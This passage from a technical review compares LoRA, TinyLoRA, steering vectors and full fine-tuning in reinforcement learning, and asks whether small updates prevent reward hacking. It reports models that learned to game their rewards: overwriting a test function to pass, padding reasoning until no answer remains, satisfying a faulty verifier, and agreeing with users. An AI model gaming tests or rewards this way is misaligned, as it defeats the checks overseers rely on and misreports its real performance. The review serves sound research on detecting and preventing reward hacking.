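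Supervised training needed more capacity than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained for one pass over Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and part of OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters did too at first, then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the sooner they did. They kept improving after that, but by less per step. This fits the estimate that a worked answer supplies far more information than a single reward.

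When trained on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA also fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew. The gap was about the same at every rank, so adding capacity did not close it. Thinking Machines suggests that the product BA is harder to optimize than the full matrix W, which would mean that LoRA can learn less even when it has enough capacity.

### Thirteen trained numbers

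A rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model still has about 3 million trainable parameters, because every matrix needs its own row and column. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer with a method called TinyLoRA.

TinyLoRA starts by splitting each weight matrix into its singular directions and keeping only the r strongest. The matrices U and V hold the output and input directions, and Σ holds their strengths. All three stay frozen. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small r × r matrix R between them:

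W + UΣRVᵀ

R recombines directions that the matrix already uses heavily. It has r² entries however wide the model is, but each weight matrix still needs at least one trained number. TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of random matrices:

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Each P is an r × r matrix, drawn at random before training and then fixed. Training changes only the u weights v₁ to vᵤ. Several of the model's weight matrices can share the same v₁ to vᵤ, so the number of trainable parameters can be as low as one for the whole model.

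Morris and colleagues set r to 2 in their main experiments because larger values made the results worse. With u = 1, training adjusts only how far each matrix moves along a fixed, random mixture of its two strongest input and output directions. TinyLoRA adapts 196 matrices in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so in a 13-parameter update, about 15 matrices share each parameter.

After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, the model scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. The 13 parameters occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about 0.2% of the 90,000 bits that the run's pass-or-fail rewards could have supplied.

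The size of the improvement is less clear. Morris and colleagues give the model's score before training as 76% in their text but 88.2% in a table that takes its untrained scores from an earlier paper. Training the 13 parameters added 15 points over the first baseline and about three over the second. Such scores can shift with the prompt and the method of extracting the answer, so part of the larger gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected format.

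A second set of runs trained on harder problems and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Untrained | 13–16 numbers | 196–252 numbers | 392–504 numbers | 100,352–129,024 numbers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
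| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 52.8 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Training only 13 parameters gave the seven-billion-parameter instruction model about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave it 87%. The three-billion-parameter model got less than a third of its full fine-tuning gain with 16 parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had more to gain, was still 4.5 points short of full fine-tuning with 100,352. The comparison probably favors the small updates somewhat, because Morris and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of them but took the full fine-tuning scores from the earlier paper.

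The number of trained parameters needed also depended on the starting model. Larger Qwen models needed fewer to reach 95% of their best score. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to perform equally well, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. More broadly, they propose that a large model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and only has to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

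Supervised training on GSM8K worked much less well at these sizes. The same model scored 83% with 13 trainable parameters and 84% with 120, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues argue that a worked answer does not separate the features that matter from those that don't, so training uses capacity to fit incidental wording. In reinforcement learning, features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts. However, the worked answers did not come from the model itself, and Morris and colleagues note that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

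### Steering vectors trained for reasoning

TinyLoRA changes weights, but a fixed shift in the activations can have a similar effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) added a trainable vector after every layer of two frozen models and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had about 100,000 trainable parameters in this setup. They also trained single vectors, one layer at a time. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

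| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampling at random | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always taking the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector, at one of the best layers | 40.0 | 24.7 |
| A vector after every layer | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The trained models in the table also sampled each token from their predicted probabilities. Vectors at every layer came within a point of full fine-tuning on both models, but much of the gain came from making the output less random. Always choosing the most likely token gave the untrained Llama two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and the untrained Qwen about a third.

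Sinii and colleagues then examined what some of the vectors did. A vector after Qwen's last layer, trained alone, recovered about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". When the researchers added "To" to the end of each prompt without using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was smaller. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token.

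A vector one layer earlier also made "To" more likely, along with words that describe a process (such as "calculations" in place of "solution"), line breaks, and the markers that open Python comments. In Qwen, it worked mainly through the last layer's MLP and hardly changed which tokens attended to which. The vectors in the middle of the network, which gave the best results, are harder to interpret.

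Vectors trained on one model often improved a closely related model. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-following version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The successful transfers suggest that training drew on abilities the related models already shared.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, then compared vectors, LoRA and full fine-tuning as ways to train the original model to imitate it. The vectors themselves were therefore not trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B, they covered 16 layers and had 40,960 parameters in total.

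When the original model learned from the teacher's judgments of its own attempts, LoRA and full fine-tuning did about equally well. Vectors recovered more than 85% of the gain on most tasks, which included mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following. They recovered a similar share in ordinary supervised training, where the model imitated answers the teacher had written. So supervised training does not always need a large update, though it may when the worked answers are far from what the model would have written itself.

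Vectors did much worse with teachers that had not gone through reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed. When the teacher's answers were further from the student's, full fine-tuning did best, LoRA came second and vectors came last. LoRA's place in that order is uncertain because Cai and colleagues trained it at a fifth of the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, while the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the full fine-tuning rate.

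A vector's position also limits what it can learn. Vectors near the output did poorly, even though the training signal reaching them was about as strong as elsewhere. When Cai and colleagues let the vector's strength vary from token to token while keeping its direction fixed, performance improved at all four late layers they tried. A constant-strength control with the same number of trained parameters did not bring the same improvement. Later layers can turn a shift made early in the network into different effects in different contexts, but a shift made near the end passes through few layers and has little chance to be changed this way.

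### Collapse at high rank

More capacity can make training fail. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. It varied only the LoRA rank, keeping the learning rate fixed.

| Rank | Trained numbers (millions) | Accuracy (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 79.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10.9 | 79.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 22 | 78.1 | 4.7 |
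| 16 | 43.6 | 76.2 | 7.1 |
| 32 | 87.2 | 77.3 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 174 | 73.1 | 13.8 |
| 128 | 348 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
| 256 | 696 | 2.3 | 18.0 |

Effective rank estimates how many directions an update really uses, based on how evenly its strength is spread across its singular values. The rank-256 adapter had an effective rank of only about 18, so a cap on rank may be far above what training would have used.

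The full sweep has only one run at each rank, but Kazakov and Javat repeated part of it with a second random seed. Rank 64 again worked and rank 256 again failed. Results were worse with larger batches. At a batch size of 128, rank 64 fell below 9% with both seeds. Because each run made a single pass over the data, larger batches also meant fewer training steps, which hurt performance at rank 8 too.

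Full fine-tuning, which can change all eight billion weights, scored 77.3% under the same procedure, so having too many trainable parameters cannot alone explain the collapse. Thinking Machines found no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat attribute the collapse to the combination of rank, batch size, learning-rate schedule and number of steps, and say that tuning each rank separately could move the boundary. The smaller differences in the table mean little, since full fine-tuning scores ranged from 64.5% to 77.7% across three seeds.

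Kazakov and Javat argue that adapters with more structure are more stable. Their evidence is good for QuanTA, which builds its update from a network of small tensors. QuanTA reached 84.0% in the main setting, which used a batch size of 64, and 65.8% at a batch size of 256, where rank-8 LoRA reached 20.3%. Their evidence is weaker for DoRA, a variant of LoRA that separates the length of each weight column from its direction. In the main setting, neither DoRA nor LoRA collapsed at any rank from 8 to 64, and they did not test DoRA at rank 128 or above.

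Cai and colleagues found a possible early warning of collapse in their reinforcement learning runs. In healthy training, the shift in the model's activations stayed mostly outside the directions along which the original model's activations vary most. In runs that later collapsed, the shift began to move into those directions before the score fell. Blocking that part of the training signal kept runs stable for 2,000 steps. This restricts where the update can go without changing the number of trained parameters.

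### Where small updates learned less

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, are less optimistic about very small updates. In a comparison of more than 12 kinds of adapter on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one, they conclude that reinforcement learning has an "expressivity floor", below which an update is too small to learn complex reasoning. They place rank-1 LoRA below this floor, along with VeRA, which freezes random LoRA matrices and trains only scaling vectors.

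Their published averages are not plain means of the six benchmark scores in the same table, so both appear below.

| Update | Published average | Plain mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| IA³ | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Even rank-32 LoRA learned nothing on the plain mean. Too little capacity is unlikely to be the reason, since smaller adapters did well elsewhere. The main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which probably disadvantaged LoRA relative to full fine-tuning and may have hurt VeRA even more. Morris and colleagues tuned the rate for each update size and got large gains from training a few hundred parameters, though on larger models. The "floor" may therefore be partly due to the training settings.

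PiSSA failed differently, by destroying abilities the model already had. Yin and colleagues think this happened because PiSSA starts from each matrix's strongest singular directions, which conflicts with how reinforcement learning changes a model. That explanation is hard to reconcile with TinyLoRA, whose updates use only the two strongest directions in each matrix.

There is better evidence outside mathematics that restricting fine-tuning can reduce performance. When Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B-Base on logic puzzles, rank-8 LoRA solved 11.8% of the test puzzles, DoRA 16.6%, full fine-tuning 19.1% and QuanTA 20.6%. Each figure comes from one run, and they did not tune the settings for each method. But QuanTA scored highest while training less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, so the number of trained parameters alone doesn't explain LoRA's lower score.

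In one test, full fine-tuning transferred worse than rank-16 LoRA. Kazakov and Javat took models trained on the hard DeepMath problems and tested them on 60 AIME problems. The LoRA model scored 9.95% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 1.35%, although the two had done about equally well on DeepMath. The smaller update may have preserved more general skill, but they ran each method only once, and Thinking Machines found no such gap on AIME with the same base model.

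### Room for an exploit

When training on mathematics with a reliable checker, a developer can usually restrict an update severely and lose little performance. But the same results weaken the case for restriction as a defence against reward hacking. If training a few hundred parameters is enough to raise a model's scores across six benchmarks, it is probably also enough to teach the model a similarly simple exploit.

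Several of the changes researchers identified were simple habits, such as opening with "To", writing out calculations or giving longer answers. With an accurate reward, these habits helped the model reach correct answers. If a flawed reward favoured length or a certain opening regardless of correctness, the model could learn that habit through an update of the same size.

Kazakov and Javat designed their reward to guard against one such exploit. Their base model had to learn an answer format as well as mathematics, so they gave it a bonus for using the right format. They capped the bonus at 0.75, below the 1.0 for a correct answer, so that the model could not earn more by perfecting the format than by solving the problem. They applied the same rule, along with penalties for empty reasoning and repetition, to every adapter and to full fine-tuning.

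Based on the earlier calculation in bits, shrinking the update would probably prevent the model from learning a hard task before it prevented the exploit. For example, Llama needed more trained parameters than Qwen to learn the same mathematics, but it might need very few to learn to write longer answers.

Fixed vectors near the output may block some exploits, because they cannot easily produce different behaviour in different contexts. They may therefore stop a model from learning to cheat only when it notices a weak test, but not from learning a habit that pays off on nearly every prompt. The protection would be weaker earlier in the network, since later layers can make the effect of a fixed vector depend on context.

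Removing the one direction that an exploit uses might not be enough either. Cai and colleagues trained a series of vectors for science questions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first gave 67.5% accuracy, and the eighth still gave 62.0%. Sinii and colleagues found less redundancy in mathematics, where replacement vectors at two middle layers did not match the originals. Neither group tested an exploit, but if exploits are as redundant as the science vectors, a model could learn the same exploit through another direction after a developer removed the first.

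## Reward overoptimization under low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

A small update can usually encode an exploit, but a model restricted to small updates might still learn the exploit later than it would under full fine-tuning, or lose less true quality to it. Testing this requires tracking the proxy reward and true quality separately during training. Researchers have done this carefully for ordinary RLHF. There is less evidence on low-rank adapters, and most of it comes from experiments that changed several things at once or had no matching full fine-tuning run.

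### The shape of overoptimization

In RLHF, true quality usually means human judgement, which is expensive to collect at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. The researchers had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a language model to maximize a proxy's score, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

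They plotted both scores against the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The proxy score kept rising, roughly in a straight line at larger distances. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With both scores set to zero at the start, the gold score in reinforcement learning fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α mostly determines the early gains and β determines how fast they fade. (The formula fails very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

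The gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55. Lowering β by 10%, to 0.45, moves the peak out to 11.5 nats and makes it 12% higher.

Larger proxy reward models gave a lower β, while a single value of α fitted all sizes. Better reward models therefore delay overoptimization and make it milder. If small updates are themselves a defence, they should also raise the peak of the gold score, not just slow the model's progress towards it.

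*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The proxy score can also rise while the true score falls when the scorer is a flawed program. In one experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of answers that a faulty verifier accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Each run sampled only 320 answers, but all five runs showed the same pattern. Before reinforcement learning began, about 39% of all answers (56.2% of those the verifier accepted) already exploited the fault, so training only had to reinforce a common behaviour.

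### Distance, model size and the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

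A low-rank adapter that helps only by keeping the model close to its starting point would be another form of early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to training time. An adapter that moves more slowly would follow the same curve of true reward against d but reach the peak later. After a fixed number of steps, it could look much safer than full fine-tuning even if both would peak at the same true reward.

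Some evidence suggests that distance alone does not determine true reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied resets, in which the current model periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty. In theory, k rounds of training with penalty β have the same optimal policy as a single round with penalty β/k. In the experiments, the two procedures reached roughly similar proxy rewards, but the runs with resets had significantly higher true reward. The path training takes can therefore affect the result, as well as the optimum of the objective. A low-rank adapter also changes the path, so it could have its own effect, though this experiment did not test adapters.

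Model size is relevant because a larger model has more weights to change. Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The fivefold increase in parameters therefore did not make overoptimization worse. This is only indirect evidence about adapters, because the larger model was also more capable at the start, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

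The study of direct alignment methods found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated from the preference data. If low-rank adapters behave the same way, restricting the update could make a model more likely to exploit these features. Nobody seems to have tested whether lowering the rank has this effect.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence also has a weakness, because a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n reaches a divergence of only about 10 nats even with 60,000 answers to choose from, and it both gained and lost gold score at much smaller divergences than reinforcement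 learning did. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score. A comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning should therefore plot gold score against both KL divergence and proxy score.

### RLHF with a rank-8 adapter

The idea that LoRA itself restrains reward optimization comes largely from Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*. They trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model. The adapters had rank 8 and covered only the attention matrices. They compared this model with a fully fine-tuned PPO model already released by AlpacaFarm. Both models started from the same supervised checkpoint and were trained against the same reward model.

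They measured quality as the share of 805 instructions on which a panel of language models preferred the model's answer to that of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also had each model write biographies of 183 people, split them into factual claims and calculated the percentage that were correct.

| Training | Penalty | Win rate (%) | Correct claims (%) | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
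| Supervised only | none | 37.0 | 39.7 | 121 |
| PPO, full fine-tuning | KL | 46.7 | 34.5 | 248 |
| PPO, LoRA | KL | 47.5 | 39.4 | 171 |
| PPO, LoRA | Jensen–Shannon | 49.8 | 38.2 | 199 |
| PPO, LoRA | none | 48.2 | 38.4 | 218 |

(Jensen–Shannon divergence is a relative of KL divergence that compares each model with the average of the two.)

The LoRA model trained without a penalty did slightly better than the fully fine-tuned model trained with one. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA acts as a regularizer because it leaves most of the weights unchanged. But they lacked the computing power to fully fine-tune a model without the penalty, an experiment they describe as critical for testing their hypothesis. Full fine-tuning might have done equally well without the penalty, in which case the result would not show a benefit specific to LoRA.

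The two training runs also differed in length. The LoRA results come from step 100, while the released model had trained for the equivalent of 40 steps in the LoRA setup. Its developers had picked that checkpoint by win rate. Lowering α, which scales the adapter's effect, from 64 to 1 reduced the win rate by about six points, far more than the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

The results on factual accuracy are more suggestive. PPO with full fine-tuning lowered the share of correct claims by 5.2 points, while PPO with LoRA lowered it by 0.3 to 1.5 points. However, the fully fine-tuned model's biographies were 45% longer than those of the LoRA model with the same kind of penalty. Longer biographies have to include more obscure facts, which a model is more likely to get wrong.

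The LoRA model without a penalty wrote biographies closer in length to those of the fully fine-tuned model. They contained roughly 13 correct claims and 21 wrong ones, against 13 and 24 for the fully fine-tuned model. Among the LoRA models, accuracy was one percentage point lower at 218 tokens than at 171. At that rate, another 30 tokens would lower accuracy by less than one more point, but the actual gap is 3.9 points, so length probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The rest could come from LoRA or from any of the other differences between the runs, and there was only one fully fine-tuned PPO model to measure.

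The same experiments show overoptimization under LoRA. Win rates were highest at a KL divergence of about 0.05 to 0.12 per token and dropped significantly beyond that, but the proxy reward kept rising in proportion to √KL until about 0.16 per token. Between about 0.12 and 0.16, the reward model gave the LoRA models higher scores while the judges preferred their answers less often. The plot of win rates combines checkpoints from several kinds of penalty, so it does not track a single run, but it has the shape Gao and colleagues found.

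A rank-8 adapter can move a model far enough to select a one-in-a-thousand exploit, which takes 6.9 nats by the earlier calculation. At 0.12 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 24 nats.

### Rank and KL divergence in practice

Rottman and colleagues, whose theorem gives an upper limit on KL divergence that rises with rank, also measured the divergence in training. They used GRPO to train three instruction-following models, with one to three billion parameters, on GSM8K for 300 steps per run. Without a KL penalty, divergence rose in all three models as rank increased from 4 to 128, and it was about ten times as high at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below.

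The paper describes task performance as stable across ranks, which was true for two of the three models. In Gemma-3-1B, GSM8K accuracy without a penalty rose with every increase in rank, from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, so the lower-rank adapters diverged less but also learned less.

They then compared rank-16 LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same Gemma model.

| Update | Reward with KL penalty | Reward without KL penalty |
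|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | just under 4.0 | just under 4.0 |

LoRA's KL divergence stayed at about a tenth of full fine-tuning's throughout, with or without the penalty. Adding the penalty made a smaller difference than switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA.

Rottman and colleagues included the control that Sun and colleagues lacked, but they did not tune the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. They used 0.000005 for every run, after checking that it gave a stable reward across the models. Since the best rates for the two methods usually lie far apart, the shared rate was probably too high for full fine-tuning, too low for LoRA, or both. Full fine-tuning did worse than LoRA even with the penalty, which also suggests that its settings were poor. A lower rate might have prevented the collapse and closed much of the gap in divergence.

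The shared learning rate also complicates the comparison between ranks, because its effect can change with the rank. Every run used a single random seed, although reinforcement learning results vary a lot from one seed to the next. Rottman and colleagues call their findings preliminary evidence of stability without a penalty, which seems right.

Kazakov and Javat, who also trained without a KL penalty, found the opposite pattern, in which high-rank adapters collapsed and full fine-tuning held up. The learning-rate schedule was decisive, since every method collapsed with a constant rate and their usual batch size, and a schedule with a warm-up and gradual decay prevented this. Together, the two studies suggest that collapse depends more on the combination of settings than on the number of trainable parameters.

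### Why collapse is not hacking

Collapse and reward hacking can leave a model equally useless, but hacking raises the proxy reward. In the Gemma run that collapsed, the checker's proxy reward fell to zero, so the model was not exploiting a weakness in the checker.

*hacktrace* (2026) trained ten models on coding tasks with GRPO and rank-64 adapters, varying only the random seed. Seven ended up hacking. They passed 90% to 100% of the tests they could see, but only 1.7% of their programs passed the full set. Two collapsed and passed nothing. The last passed 8.3% of the visible tests without hacking, and none of its programs passed the full set. Pass rates on the full set were near zero for all ten models, so they would not have been enough to tell the hacking models from the others.

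A method that keeps updates small may prevent collapse without preventing reward hacking. It could make hacking more likely, since exploits have more time to emerge and be reinforced in a stable run. Rottman and colleagues found evidence that low rank can stabilize training under one set of conditions. Their setup could not show whether low rank also prevents reward hacking, because GSM8K answers are easy to check and gave the models little to exploit.

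### Hacking under low-rank adapters

In *Steering RL Training*, a set of experiments published in December 2025, Qwen3-4B learned to hack reliably when trained with rank-32 adapters. It was trained on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name. A replacement that did nothing, or only printed results, earned full marks.

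Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a countermeasure, it was hacking heavily within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of its answers on test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the tests anyway. The test prompts used other names for the function, so the model had learned a general trick and not just a fixed piece of text.

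Each training step sampled 256 answers, so even at the starting rate the model would try the exploit about once every four or five steps. Reinforcement learning could therefore reward the exploit from early on.

The same experiments show that the reward strongly affects whether an adapter of fixed rank learns to hack or to program. Penalizing every answer that a perfectly accurate detector identified as a hack reduced hacking to about 0%. The penalized models also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole.

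With a detector that was wrong 10% of the time, one of three runs still learned to hack. A hack received a reward of 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if it didn't, for an average of 0.8. An honest answer that failed the tests received 0.5. So on problems the model could not solve, hacking had a higher average reward than trying honestly.

A later version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, also trains the same model on medical conversations, with a reward that partly favours agreeing with the user. The model learned to exploit that reward too.

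None of these experiments varied the rank, but Gernitis did in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford University course. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, with three seeds each, and chose the learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning in separate sweeps. Two of the project's three rewards are relevant here. The outcome reward checked the final answer against the correct one. The process reward used a second model, without access to the correct answer, to score how promising each reasoning step looked.

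With the outcome reward, training was stable at every rank, and rank 1 reached 55.0% accuracy against 55.3% for full fine-tuning. With the process reward, all 18 runs failed. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to between 46% and 51%, then fell to zero by about step 80. The models learned to write more and more reasoning steps until they reached the length limit, and stopped giving a final answer. Neither restricting training to rank 1 nor the KL penalty used in every run prevented this.

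This is the most direct evidence so far on whether rank limits reward hacking, and it is negative. The evidence is limited, though, because part of the failure came from unstable training. The method added up the scores of all later steps, so answers with many steps produced very large updates. The updates peaked at around training step 28 on average, before the answers grew long, and Gernitis argues that they pushed the models towards the exploit. The exploit was also so easy that every model found it, and because all 18 runs failed, the experiment cannot show whether a low rank can block or delay subtler exploits.

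### Constraining the output instead

A developer can also restrict how the model's predictions change without limiting the number of trainable parameters. The usual KL penalty does this for the model's answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* (ICML 2026) applies the penalty to the prompt instead.

This is possible because a language model predicts the next token at every position, including positions inside the prompt. Reinforcement learning ignores the predictions inside the prompt, since the prompt is already written. The method, called prompt KL regularization, compares them with the reference model's predictions at the same positions and penalizes the difference. The model can still change its answers in any way that earns reward, but the penalty keeps its predictions on the prompt close to the reference model's.

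On three tasks with exploitable rewards, the method kept hack rates under 3%, compared with up to 100% in standard training. Its accuracy on the true objective matched or exceeded that of standard training. The method didn't require fixing the flaw in the reward or building a detector for a particular exploit.

The proposed explanation is that models learn to hack partly by changing how they represent the task. Two further experiments support this. Steering activations on the prompt gave better combinations of low hacking and high accuracy than steering them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could also transfer hacking from one to another, or reduce it.

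The prompt penalty is more clearly related to the problem than a cap on rank is. A rank-1 adapter can change how the model processes every prompt, and in the Stanford project it had enough capacity to learn both honest mathematics and the exploit. The prompt penalty separates the two better, at least on these tasks, because learning to answer correctly apparently requires less change in how the model processes the prompt than learning to hack does. That might not hold for every exploit. Padding an answer, for example, may require little such change.

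### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied only the type of update under a reward that models can hack. The Stanford project comes closest. Other studies vary the type of update and something else together. For example, *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, used full fine-tuning for models with three to four billion parameters and rank-128 LoRA for models with seven to eight billion, so any difference could be due to model size.

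The experiment would be fairly simple to run, because the LeetCode environment with the replaceable tests is public. It has a loophole that the model almost never uses at first, hidden tests that measure true performance, and a version without the loophole. A good design would train Qwen3-4B in six ways:

- full fine-tuning
- LoRA at ranks 256, 32 and 1, on the same weight matrices
- a steering vector after every layer
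- a TinyLoRA update with a few hundred trainable parameters

Restrictions on the direction of an update, such as the trusted-direction projection in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), could be added later as separate conditions.

Each method needs its own learning rate, chosen by hidden-test accuracy in the version without the loophole. Choosing it in the version with the loophole would bias the result, because selecting for proxy reward would favour rates that lead to hacking, and selecting for hidden-test accuracy would favour rates too low for the model to find the exploit. The runs without the loophole would also show how much the model can learn with each method, which matters because a steering vector that prevents hacking but also prevents the model from learning to program better is not a useful defence.

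The main runs should have no KL penalty, with a second set at a fixed penalty to see whether the effects of the two restrictions add up. Training should continue well beyond 200 steps, since a method that learns slowly may find the loophole later. At regular checkpoints, the researchers would record the proxy reward, hidden-test accuracy, hack rate and KL divergence, then classify each finished run as honest, hacking or collapsed.

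Three seeds per method would be too few, and even ten might be. If seven of ten fully fine-tuned models hacked and only two of ten rank-1 models did, Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a p-value of about 0.07, which is not convincing evidence of a difference. With 20 seeds per method and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.004. The original LoRA runs each took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, so 120 runs of that length would take around 1,440 GPU-hours, plus the learning-rate searches and any extra steps.

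The loophole should also vary in difficulty. One version could mention the test function in the prompt for only half of the problems, so that hacking earns reward only when the model detects the opportunity. A fixed vector near the output should do poorly at this, while a LoRA adapter probably would not. Another version could use an exploit that the starting model produces far less than 0.09% of the time, because limits on information should matter most for exploits that are hard to find.

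Researchers should compare hack rates at equal steps, equal KL divergence and equal proxy reward, because an advantage that appears only at equal steps would amount to early stopping. A parallel experiment could repeat Gao and colleagues' gold-model setup at each adapter rank and fit α and β separately for each. A real defence would raise the peak gold score.

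## Restricting which directions an update may take

A cap on rank limits how many directions an update can use, but training still determines which ones. If a hack earns the most reward, training will turn even a rank-1 adapter's single output vector, b, towards whatever produces the hack. A developer could instead fix b beforehand and train only the rule that sets how much of it to add for each input. The update would still have rank 1, but training could no longer change its output direction.

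Developers can permit only a few directions or forbid a few, and forbidding a few leaves the update far more freedom. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, permitting ten directions leaves ten dimensions, while forbidding ten leaves 4,086. Forbidding directions works only if the remaining ones can't produce the unwanted behaviour. Cai and colleagues' science vectors suggest that they often can, since each vector is at right angles to the earlier ones and nearly as effective.

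### Building updates from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder supplies a ready-made list of directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁

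where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. To label a feature, researchers usually have a language model read passages that activate it strongly and describe what they have in common, such as legal terminology or the start of a paragraph.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used such a dictionary to train models on preferences. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes both the model and the decoder and trains an adapter at a single layer. The adapter reads the activation and computes one number for each feature,

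z = W_a x + b_a

then puts each number through a soft threshold:

vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) × max(0, |zᵢ| − τᵢ)

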